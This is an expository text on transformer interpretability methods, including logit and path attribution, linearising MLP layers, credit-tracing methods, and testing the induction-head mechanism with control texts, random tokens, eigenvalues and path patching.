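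Another option is to measure contributions along the gradient of the normalised logit, which accounts for changes of scale. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) argues for this in video classifiers built on VideoMamba. These are state-space models, which pass information along a recurrent state instead of through attention heads, so the measurements may not hold for transformers. The argument, however, concerns only the final normalisation, which divides by the length of the residual stream and so makes a logit depend only on the stream's direction. The gradient therefore has no component along the stream, and a contribution that only lengthens the stream scores zero.

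A single gradient also has a drawback, since the contributions it gives can add up to the wrong total. In the two-number example, the gradient of A's lead at (7, 1) is (0.032, −0.224), which gives the head −0.26 and the embedding +0.26. These signs match the removal effects, but the total is 0 instead of 1.2 because scaling every term by the same factor leaves the logits unchanged. Trędowicz and colleagues deal with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the stream before a block to the stream after it. In the example, the embedding alone gives A a lead of 2.0 and the head then adds −0.8, for a total of 1.2.

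Each block's credit is now the change in the normalised logit-lens reading across that block. The credits add up exactly, but each one depends on earlier blocks and doesn't reflect what later blocks write. On 2,000 clips from each of two datasets, Trędowicz and colleagues scored how well the attributions ranked image regions by their effect on the prediction. Compared with the plain classifier weights, the averaged gradient raised this score modestly, from 0.396 to 0.433 on one dataset and from 0.348 to 0.364 on the other.

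The individual terms of a split can be wrong even when their total nearly matches the logit. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) splits logit differences into learned features of the unembedding matrix. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect", and the feature contributions added up to 20.43. The gap of 0.06 arises because the features reconstruct the unembedding imperfectly. None of it comes from fixing the scale, since this split starts from a stream that is already normalised. A fixed-scale split by component has no gap, but in GPT-2 small it still misjudged direct effects by about half.

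### Three treatments of an MLP layer

Removing normalisation doesn't make the rest of the model linear. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. The estimates were no more accurate in the normalisation-free model. The researchers conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause the errors. Freezing attention deals with one such part, and the MLP layers are the other.

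The simplest treatment starts new paths at each MLP layer's output. The computing procedure then adds one array to the list after each MLP layer, with a row for what the layer wrote at each position. Later heads carry this array along as they do the embeddings. With attention and scales fixed, the total stays exact, but the new paths don't reach back to the input tokens. If an MLP layer at " sat" adds 1.5 to a logit through a later head, we can't tell from the split whether the layer was responding to " sat" or to something an earlier head had written there. Starting paths at single neurons gives finer terms with the same limitation, and in a one-layer model it lets us describe the whole model in virtual weights.

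One can continue a path through the MLP layer by freezing how much each neuron scales its input. A neuron adds up its inputs to get a number $z$, applies a function $f$, and writes $f(z)$ times a fixed vector. The most common choices of $f$ multiply $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1. For ReLU, the factor is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. For GELU, which GPT-2 uses, the factor rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. Recording this factor, $f(z)/z$, from a run on one text and treating it as a constant makes the layer linear, so each input to the neuron gets its own term. These terms, plus one for the bias, add up exactly to the neuron's output for that one text.

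Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from the embedding and −2 from a head. Its output is 1, which splits into 3 and −2. Removing the head raises the output to 3, a change of 2, as the split predicts. The split also predicts that removing the embedding will lower the output by 3, but the neuron switches off and the output falls only from 1 to 0. Freezing the neuron's factor leaves out this switch, much as freezing attention leaves out changes in where a head attends.

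A more drastic treatment is to replace the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which have sparsely active features in place of neurons (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Researchers train the features to reproduce what the layers do, hoping that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. Each active feature ends one set of paths and starts another. Once the attention patterns and normalisation scales are fixed, earlier features add linearly to its input, and its output is a fixed vector times its activation. These steps are exact in the replacement model, but the transcoders only approximate the original MLP layers, and whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into an error term that nobody can interpret.

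### Following credit back through the neurons

Frozen activations make it possible to trace an ordinary model all the way back to its tokens. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do this with a method called UNPACK. They treat an MLP layer like a head, as a weighted sum, with neurons in place of source positions and activations in place of attention weights. The method works backwards:

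1. Compute each component's direct contribution to the centred logit or the logit difference, holding the scale fixed. This number is the component's credit.
2. Divide a head's credit among its source positions and an MLP layer's credit among its neurons, according to how much each one wrote in a chosen direction. At the prediction itself, that is the target token's unembedding direction. Further back, it is the direction of the layer's own output.
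3. Pass each neuron's credit to the earlier components, in proportion to what they added to the neuron's input. For a head, assign one third of the credit to the query, one third to the key and one third to the value, and divide each third in the same proportional way.
4. Repeat until the credit reaches the embeddings. Keeping a record of the route gives a score for each path, and adding up the credit at each position gives a score for each token.

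Proportional division becomes unstable when inputs cancel. The ReLU neuron above would turn a credit of 1 into credits of 3 and −2, and further layers could enlarge these. UNPACK therefore divides by the net input or by 80% of the sum of absolute values, whichever is larger in magnitude. For this neuron, the divisor is 4 instead of 1, so it passes on 0.75 and −0.5, which sum to only 0.25 of the original credit. Oskin found far more cancellation among a neuron's inputs than among the final contributions to a logit, so the 80% limit probably applies often.

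UNPACK's path scores are also a different kind of quantity from the terms of a path expansion. With frozen attention, the path expansion follows only the value route, and each term is measured in logits. UNPACK gives two thirds of a head's credit to the query and key routes, and it stops using the target's direction after the first step. Chen and colleagues report that their results were stable across the settings they tried, but the scores are still shares of credit assigned by a chosen rule.

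UNPACK's routes were tested on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". Kevin Wang and others had already mapped a circuit of 26 heads for this task by path patching, which replaces the values passed along chosen connections with values from another prompt. Over 100 prompts, UNPACK found the expected earlier heads at least 95% of the time for each known connection, with a median rank of 3 or better. It also placed them on the right branch. The heads that suppress the repeated name had a median rank of 1 among the query inputs to the heads that copy the answer, but 10 among the key inputs.

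These rankings left out the first layer, whose components received high credit on every prompt. To test whether that credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues compared the prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. The circuit's heads in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the control prompts, while the first-layer components appeared about as often as before. Credit on the original prompts alone wouldn't have separated the two groups.

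Negative routes raise the same difficulty. The second "Bob" in the sentence triggers the suppression of "Bob" as an answer, yet UNPACK gave it 7.3% of the positive credit for "Bob" over "Alice". In control prompts without a repeated name, a name in the same place received 23.9% of the credit for predicting itself and 8.7% of the credit for predicting an unrelated name. The 7.3% combines the effects of copying and suppression, and the suppression is visible only when that figure is compared with the 23.9%.

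Chen and colleagues tested the token scores by blanking out input tokens in 300 sentences, once from the highest-scoring down and once from the lowest-scoring up. The gap between the two probability curves averaged 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for the existing method Information Flow Routes, and about zero for a random order. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they also compared the strength of each component's connections to later layers with the damage from cutting those connections. The rank correlations within layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. This supports the connection strengths, which are calculated separately from the credit assigned to paths.

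Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, pass vectors backwards instead of shares of credit. They start with the target token's unembedding row. At each layer, they compute which vector at each position would raise the target's logit through the frozen layer, and add it to the vector that skips the layer. The dot product of the resulting vector with a component's output scores all of that component's later routes together. In an attention-only model with frozen attention, following only the value routes would make this score the exact sum of the component's path terms. The method is fast because one backward pass scores every component, but it gives only totals, not the separate paths.

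Jantsch and colleagues' main test models have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies a gate activation by an "up" value and writes the product times a fixed vector. Freezing the gate activation makes the product linear in the up value. The gate activation is a nonlinear function of its input, so for the route through the gate they replace that function with the ratio of its output to its input from the run. If the gate activation is 2 and the up value is 3, the route through either one would by itself receive the whole product, 6, so they give each route half the weight. In attention heads, they give half the weight to the value and a quarter each to the query and key, using a first-order approximation of the softmax.

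With that approximation, the input scores no longer add up exactly to the target logit. Over 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap between the two was 0.73, where 0 would be an exact match. Input-token scores were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on the value and up routes, while component scores were most accurate with about 20%. The model's parameters don't determine which weighting is correct, and Jantsch and colleagues chose equal weights as a compromise.

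On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared their scores for all 1,024 attention heads with activation patching, which replaces each head's output with its value from another prompt. Among the heads with a clear causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and every sign agreed. Over all heads, the correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to about 900 heads whose effects are so small that their order is almost arbitrary. They also ranked heads and neurons together and removed or restored the top ones. On factual prompts, their method did best, with a combined score of 123.5 against 92.8 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. On the sentences about names, ranking by activation size did better, with 92.9 against 86.9.

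Both groups tested models with at least twelve layers. In a model with one to four layers, it is practical to keep the exact split that starts new paths at each MLP layer, and use these approximate methods only to trace where an MLP layer's input came from.

### Explaining where the heads attended

Attribution graphs built from transcoder features freeze the attention patterns, and Kamath and colleagues say this made the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it didn't show why the model had attended to that word.

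Their remedy, QK attributions, expands the attention score as in the 81-term expansion for a two-layer model, but with features in place of heads. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features, a bias and a reconstruction error. Each term of the score then pairs a feature in the query with a feature in the key, or involves the bias or the error. If the head's input is normalised, each feature's vector first passes through the linearised normalisation.

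For "Aunt Sally", the large terms came from two preferences, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, because other heads partly compensated. When they froze the remaining heads' attention patterns, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. With a longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found the classic induction match, between "Mary" in the query and "the token after Mary" in the key.

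To learn which heads carried each link, Kamath and colleagues placed features at every layer of the residual stream, so that no link could pass through a chain of heads. They computed each head's share from the features' activations, the attention weight and the head's output-value matrix. Links through MLP layers, however, are not linear in this setup, whereas they would be with transcoders, and they may hold only for the prompt under study.

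The method was most informative where frozen attention would have hidden the step that determined the answer. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer received strong input from the word "banana", but through different heads. The match between "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "banana" and "red" did the reverse. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

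QK attributions, like the 81-term expansion, only cover the computation up to the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every source position, including the negative terms that kept a head from attending there, but they still have to pick out the important terms by hand.

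## How does a path split test a proposed mechanism?

A path split describes how a model arrived at one prediction. It tests a proposed mechanism only if the researcher has worked out in advance which path should carry the logit, from which source token, with which sign and in which texts, and what result would count against the mechanism. Otherwise it is easy to find an explanation that fits the results, because even a two-layer model produces hundreds of terms for a short text, and the largest will look important whatever the model is doing.

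Induction is a good example because the rule is short (after A B … A, predict B) and small models follow it. Most of the evidence below dates from 2021 and 2022.

### Why the mechanism needs two layers

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the previous-token head writes information about the first " cat" (position 2) at " sat" (position 3). The induction head uses this information through K-composition to attend from the final " cat" (position 9) to position 3, and the embedding of " sat" determines what the head copies.

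A single layer can't do this. A first-layer head computes its score for a position from the receiving token, the source token and their positions, so its score for " sat" cannot depend on which token came before " sat". Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each head a "smeared" key, a trainable mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

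Here $\alpha$ is a learned number for each head, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. They measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Ordinary one-layer models never gained much from the extra context. With smeared keys, one-layer models did gain from it, and models with two or more layers gained earlier in training. This fits the claim that ordinary one-layer models fail to gain because their keys don't contain the previous token, although smeared keys could also help a model in other ways.

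### From the mechanism to a table

The mechanism predicts that the lead of " sat" over a rival such as " ran" comes mainly from one term, which starts at position 3 and passes through a second-layer head:

$$A^h_{9,3}\,\Big[\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)_{\text{sat},\,\text{sat}}-\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)_{\text{ran},\,\text{sat}}\Big]$$

The term should be positive. The contribution of the path from the earlier " cat" through the previous-token head and then the induction head can have any sign or size, because the mechanism uses the previous-token head's record only to direct the induction head's attention.

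A large positive term in one sentence is weak evidence, so the next step is to test a control text that breaks the repetition and changes as little else as possible. Replacing the first " cat" with " bus" gives "The bus sat on the mat. The cat". The virtual weights in the brackets and the tokens at positions 3 and 9 stay the same. If the term shrinks, the attention weight must have shrunk (or, in a model with normalisation, a scale must have changed). Using " dog" instead of " bus" would be worse, since a head that matches similar tokens might still respond to it.

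Both tables add up to their own logit difference, so one can subtract them row by row. The last column then splits the effect of the repetition itself. These numbers are invented:

| Path (" sat" minus " ran") | Repeated text | Control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| First-layer heads | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second-layer heads, from position 3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Second-layer heads, from other positions | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
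| Paths through two heads | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The direct path lowers the logit of " sat" relative to " ran" by the same amount in both texts, because the current token is the same, so it cancels in the comparison. Nearly all of the change is where we would expect it under the proposed mechanism.

Before computing such tables for, say, 100 pairs of texts, a researcher might decide that the induction account fails if position 3 supplies less than two thirds of the average change, or if its change is positive in fewer than 90 pairs. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but a researcher who sets them afterwards can always choose ones that the result meets. The test also can't fail if someone picks the head with the largest term and then reports that its term is large, so the texts used to choose heads should be different from the texts used to test them.

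Some behaviours have no good control. Chen and colleagues used matched prompts to expose credit unrelated to the task, but they had no such prompts for the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year.

### A rival that copies without matching

Suppose a head copies whatever it attends to, and attends from each token to earlier tokens that often follow it in ordinary text. At the final " cat" it attends to " sat" because " sat" often follows " cat" in ordinary text. It would do so even if " cat" had not come before " sat" earlier in the sequence.

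Copying heads are common. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be of this kind. Some came close to induction because of how the tokeniser splits words. For example, the name " Ralph" is one token when it follows a space, but it splits into "R" and "alph" when it doesn't. A head can attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph" without any information about which token preceded which.

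This rival mechanism can predict natural text very well. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) ran a one-layer attention-only model on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot" at the last three appearances of "Potters". A one-layer model has no induction heads, so a confident prediction of a repeated name is not evidence of induction.

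For "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the two accounts also predict the same row in the path table, a positive contribution to " sat" from position 3 through one head. The head's layer doesn't distinguish them either, because a second-layer head can also be a plain copying head. The two accounts make different predictions for other texts.

| Text | Induction head | Copying head |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat sat … The cat" | Raises " sat" from position 3 | Raises " sat" from position 3 |
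| "The bus sat … The cat" | Contribution mostly disappears | Contribution mostly remains |
| " sat" replaced by a token that rarely follows " cat" | Raises the new token | Little effect on the new token |
| A block of random tokens, repeated | Raises the correct next token above the rest of the block | No consistent preference within the block |

For a head whose queries and keys contain only embeddings and positions, the second row gives an exact prediction. Replacing " cat" with " bus" changes only the score of position 2. The softmax may rescale the weights on the other positions, but it can't change their ratios. If the head gave " sat" four times as much attention as " mat" before the replacement, it must still give " sat" exactly four times as much afterwards. For an induction head, this ratio should fall sharply.

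### Repeated random tokens

The last row of the table is the hardest test for induction and the strongest evidence against the rival mechanism, a copying head. Elhage and colleagues drew tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. From the second pass onwards, induction can predict every token, but a copying head cannot. Its attention scores come from a fixed table of which tokens go together, and neighbouring tokens in a random sequence are unrelated. It may score a pair highly by chance, but this averages out over many random sequences.

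Comparing the correct token's logit with that of another token in the same block removes the credit for copying indiscriminately. For example, suppose a block of 50 different tokens is followed by the first one again, and a copying head spreads its attention evenly over all 51 positions. If each token's virtual weight on its own logit is 10, the head raises the correct next token by about 0.2 relative to the vocabulary average. But it raises every other token in the block by at least as much, so its contribution is zero relative to another token that appears once. An induction head that puts 0.8 of its attention on the right position and spreads the rest evenly raises the correct token by about 8 relative to the others in the block.

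Even with random tokens, a head can find the right token without matching anything if every block is the same length. With 50-token blocks, it can simply attend 49 positions back every time. Elhage and colleagues found heads in their one-layer models that attend mainly by relative position, though only to the current or previous token, and explain how their position embeddings would let a head select any fixed distance. Varying the block length prevents a head from finding the right token this way.

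"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that the heads identified as induction heads in its two-layer model attended to the expected positions in repeated random text. It treats this as strong evidence, since ordinary word statistics couldn't help there. The paper displays each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the source position. These heads attend to the first token when they find no match, and the value vector there is small, so a raw attention weight would make that position look important. The weighted values show how large a vector each head moved from each position, but not whether that vector raised the right logit.

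For the logits, Elhage and colleagues used natural text. They displayed the contributions of an induction head, 1:8, on the *Harry Potter* paragraph. The head attended to earlier copies of upcoming tokens, such as the pieces of "Dursley" and "Potters", and helped to predict them. The researchers warned that attention patterns on a single well-known paragraph are weak evidence of how a head behaves in general.

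Olsson and colleagues later defined an induction head as one that both attends to the right position and raises the right logit on repeated random tokens. In a comment published with their paper, Tom Lieberum reported using this criterion to find candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL. Because the criterion selects heads by their behaviour, it is not a discovery that these heads copy repeated text, and the mechanism behind the copying still needs a separate test.

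### Checking the weights

The mechanism also makes predictions that can be tested without running the model on text. An induction head's OV circuit should make each token raise its own logit. In the attention scores, the term that passes through the previous-token head should be largest when the token recorded by that head matches the current one. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions using the eigenvalues of the corresponding matrices. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination.

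Olsson and colleagues condense the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ into one number:

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

It is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, −1 if all are negative, and about 0 for a random matrix. Calculating it takes little compute because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so multiplying the factors of a head's OV circuit in a different order replaces a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix with a 64 by 64 one.

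When Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by the positivity of the two matrices, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are strongly positive. They considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their large K-composition and one axis of the plot comes from the same term. They answered that a large term need not be positive.

The correction to their composition diagram doesn't change that answer. For K-composition, the faulty code measured how much a second-layer head's query reads from the subspace that a first-layer head writes to. Induction depends on this overlap, so the faulty diagram showed the induction circuit clearly and hid most other composition. But the quantity was still a Frobenius norm, which stays the same when every entry of a matrix changes sign, so selecting heads by it could favour large eigenvalues but not positive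 ones over negative ones.

A limitation of the statistic itself is more serious. Positive eigenvalues mean copying on average, and individual tokens can be exceptions. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV circuit, whose columns give the effects of attending to A and to B:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible value. Yet attending to A lowers the logit of A by 1 and raises the logit of B by 3. For a claim about a particular token, the relevant entry of the OV circuit is better evidence than the eigenvalues, and the path table already includes that entry as a factor.

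### Where the simple account falls short

In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends further back. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, a later write-up on two-layer attention-only models, describes how an induction head can use this kind of input to continue repeated sequences two to five tokens long, by combining with a head that stores a rough average of the last four or five tokens.

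In a replication, Redwood Research measured how much the simple account misses. Adam Scherlis reported the work in another comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The two-layer attention-only models reliably developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The team replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head.

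Attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the difference for the previous-token head. Attention to the first token and to exact matches of the form A B … A recovered only about 65% for the induction head. Adding matches of two tokens (A B C … A B, predict C) recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests hypotheses of this kind in a similar model by replacing activations with those from other texts.

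Saanum (2025) likewise found that some induction heads use what preceded the repeated token. A path table can detect this if the repeated token was followed by different tokens earlier in the text. In X A B … Y A C … X A, a head that matches only A should favour B or C only because of their positions or differences in how strongly it copies them. A head that also uses the token before A should favour B. Replacing the final X with Y should reverse the preference, and comparing the two cases cancels any fixed advantage of either token.

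Results like these refute the simplest version of the induction mechanism, but not the mechanism itself. A researcher who had predicted no difference between B and C would have to count that prediction as wrong and revise the account, even though the main term in the table had the right source and sign.

### Measuring whole groups of paths

The induction account has no need for virtual attention heads. Elhage and colleagues had seen no significant V-composition in their two-layer model, which suggested that virtual heads did little, but that inference could be wrong. With twelve heads in each layer there are 144 virtual heads, and many small contributions might add up to a large one. They therefore devised a way to measure how much all paths of a given length reduce the loss, without listing the paths:

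1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save the output that each head computes, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, once for each further length of path.

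In step 2, only the embeddings enter the stream, so the loss is that of the direct path alone, and the saved outputs are what each head computes from the embeddings. Step 3 adds these outputs, which brings in every path through one head. During this run, the second-layer heads read a stream that includes the first layer's output, so their newly saved outputs contain the two-head paths, and the next run adds those. The difference between two successive losses is the marginal effect of adding paths of one length. In a two-layer model, the second pass through step 3 should reproduce the loss of the normal run, which is a useful check on the code.

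The two-layer A B A model from earlier shows the arithmetic, if B is the correct next token.

| Paths included | A | B | C | Loss on B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Adding paths through one head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Adding paths through two heads | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.41 |

One-head paths reduce the loss by 0.21 nats and the two-head path by 0.14. Unlike contributions to a logit, these reductions depend on the order in which the paths are added. Adding the first-layer head right after the direct path reduces the loss by 0.52 nats, while adding it after the second-layer head reduces the loss by 0.86. The loss reduction from a group of paths therefore has to be reported along with which other paths were already present.

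In the trained two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that virtual attention heads had only a small marginal effect on the loss. Most of the reduction in loss came from the direct path and individual heads, with second-layer heads contributing more than first-layer heads. The researchers concluded that work on such a model should concentrate on the second-layer heads, but cautioned that virtual heads might matter more in larger models.

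This agrees with the induction account, in which the copied token reaches the output through a second-layer head alone, but it is a weak test of that account. Most second-layer heads in the model took no part in any strong composition, and Elhage and colleagues regarded them as roughly a larger collection of plain copying and association heads. Even if all the second-layer heads were of this kind, the second layer might still contribute more. An average over ordinary text could also hide a virtual head that is important for a few rare tokens.

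The result is also not evidence for or against K-composition. Every run uses attention patterns from the complete model, so the previous-token head still influences where the second-layer heads attend, even in the runs that exclude two-head paths.

Olsson and colleagues used the same separation to remove one head at a time. Their "pattern-preserving" ablation deletes a head's output from the residual stream but leaves later attention patterns unchanged, which amounts to deleting every path-table term that passes through the head. In small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement in predictions between the 50th and the 500th token appeared to come from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually made this improvement larger, because the damaged model predicted some tokens badly early on but could predict them later by copying.

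If the induction account is right, pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head should do little harm, because the terms that pass through that head are incidental. A full ablation, which lets later attention patterns change, should do a great deal of harm. The difference between the two isolates the head's influence on those patterns, which the path table leaves out.

### When the losses were clearer than the attribution

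Hernandez and colleagues trained models on data in which a small part repeated many times, and found that this damaged copying more than it damaged prediction in general. To find out what had happened inside a two-layer attention-only model trained this way, they compared it with a control model trained on unique text.

The losses on individual tokens showed the damage. On the second appearance of "Dursley" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph, the control model gave the final piece, "ley", a probability of 92%, and the model trained on repeated data gave it 10%. For the "ley" in "unDursleyish", where the name appears inside an unfamiliar word, the probabilities were 68% and 0.4%, so the odds differed by a factor of about 500. The damage was uneven, and the model trained on repeated data did slightly better on a few repeated names.

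Hernandez and colleagues then used logit attribution to decide between two explanations. If the induction head had become weaker, its positive contribution to repeated names should be smaller than in the control. If other heads were interfering, the induction head's contribution should be about the same, but the other heads should add more to the logits of wrong tokens or subtract more from those of right ones. They ran both models on two copies of the paragraph and coloured each token by the heads' contributions. The other heads looked more active in the model trained on repeated data. Both effects seemed present but weak, and they reported no clear evidence for either explanation and found the token losses easier to interpret.

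One possible reason is that many small changes in logits can add up to a large change in probability. If twelve heads each contributed 0.5 less to the logit difference between the right token and a rival, the odds between the two would fall by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400, but no single head would stand out in a coloured text. Summing the induction head's terms and the other heads' terms separately, over every repeated name, would be a more sensitive comparison than inspection by eye.

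Hernandez and colleagues also suggested that in a two-layer model trained on 50% repeated data, a plain copying or association head had entirely replaced the induction head. That model's loss on the *Harry Potter* paragraph did not fall as they gave it more copies. A natural test would be to use random tokens, where a plain copying or association head should stop contributing but an induction head should not. If neither kind of head stands out, the per-token losses still show that copying has become worse, but the cause remains unknown.

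### Different mechanisms, same table

A model can pass every path-table test described so far without using K-composition. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a second induction mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position embeddings to the residual stream. An earlier head at the final " cat" attends to the previous " cat" at position 2 and copies its position. The induction head uses that position in its query, shifted by one, to attend to position 3. This mechanism uses composition on the query side and doesn't involve a previous-token head.

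Both mechanisms give the same main term in the path table: " sat", from position 3, through the later head, with a positive sign. Replacing the first " cat" with " bus" removes this term under either mechanism, because there is no earlier " cat" left to find. Both mechanisms also work on random tokens. A table that matches a proposed mechanism shows that the output came through the predicted path, but not why the head attended to that position.

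Sometimes the architecture rules out a mechanism. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied use positions only to compute queries and keys, so no head can copy a position and the second mechanism is impossible. According to an exercise from the Transformer Circuits Thread, the same is true of rotary attention, a common way of handling position, so the reader's task is to build the K-composition version instead.

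Otherwise one has to expand the attention score. Under K-composition, the expansion should contain a large positive term involving the previous-token head's output in the key at position 3. Under the position-copying mechanism, the large positive term should involve an earlier head's output in the query at position 9. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues traced the key inputs of four known induction heads over 100 prompts. Previous-token heads appeared among those inputs in 98% of cases, with a median rank of 3, while heads that detect duplicate tokens appeared in 10%. This supports K-composition in those four heads, although the ranking left out the first layer and measured attribution, not the effect of removing the connection.

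## Does the mechanism still hold when individual paths are replaced?

The contributions in a path table sum to the logit whatever mechanism set the attention weights, so a correct total is no evidence for a proposed mechanism. A better test is to change what flows along one path and rerun the rest of the model, so that later attention patterns and normalisation scales can respond. If the induction account is right, the induction head's key at " sat" needs only what the previous-token head wrote there. The head should still attend to " sat" when a researcher replaces everything else that feeds that key with values from an unrelated text.

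### Giving each path its own input

Replacing individual paths is called path patching. Kevin Wang and others introduced it to measure how one head influences the input of another, in their study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about names. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. *APP* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used ways to find circuits, and notes that researchers often combine it with logit attribution.

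Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big)+f_0(x)+x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output. Labelling the four copies separately gives

$$G_T(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

With the same input in all four places, the expanded network computes exactly what the original does. But we can now change $x_3$, which feeds the path through both layers, and leave the other three paths alone. Neither layer has to be linear, so nothing has to be frozen. A test then takes five steps:

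1. Choose a set of texts and a measure of how much two outputs differ, such as the absolute difference in loss.
2. Expand the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. In a transformer, a path can enter a head through the query, the key or the value, and these count as separate paths.
3. Name the important paths, meaning those that the proposed mechanism needs.
4. Run the expanded network with the original text on the important paths and another text on all the rest.
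5. Compare the output with that of the original model, and average the difference over many pairs of texts.

The replacement text goes to the paths that supposedly don't matter. If the account is right the output should stay the same, and a large change counts against it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turn the result into a score, the proportion explained:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }|L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{original}}|}{\text{average of }|L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{original}}|}$$

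Here $L$ is the loss on a token, and the baseline run feeds the replacement text to every path under study. The score is 100% if the patched run reproduces the original loss on every token. It is 0% if the account does only as well as a claim that none of these paths matters, and negative if it does worse.

### Another input or zero?

Setting a path to zero tests a different claim. Suppose that $x$ in the small network is always 1 or −1, that $f_0$ outputs 10 for either input, and that $f_1(u)=\max(0,\,u-8)$. The original input is 1.

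| Change to what the second layer receives | $u$ | $f_1(u)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| First layer's output taken from $x=-1$ | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| First layer's output set to zero | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| $x$ itself taken from $x=-1$ | 9 | 1 | 12 |

The first layer's output carries no information about $x$, so replacing it with its value from the other input changes nothing. Setting it to zero lowers the output by 3 because the second layer then receives a 1. In normal use, the second layer receives only 9 or 11.

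Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for replacing a component's output with its value from another text. A researcher who calls a component unimportant usually means that its output holds no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the model would work without it, because later layers may rely on the output's typical size and spread. Values from another text keep that size and spread and break only the connection with the correct answer. Setting the output to zero or to its average over many texts removes the natural variation and may introduce a value that the component never produces.

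Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared replacement and noise corruption in GPT-2 small, using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% and 83.9% when each of two heads in turn received a version of the prompt corrupted by random noise, but stayed at 88.0% and 88.3% when they received the prompt with a different number. The researchers suspect that these heads help to recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping one number for another preserves that information, so the replacement test identifies heads that use the number's value. They add that, without a known ground truth, it is impossible to tell which method describes the model more accurately.

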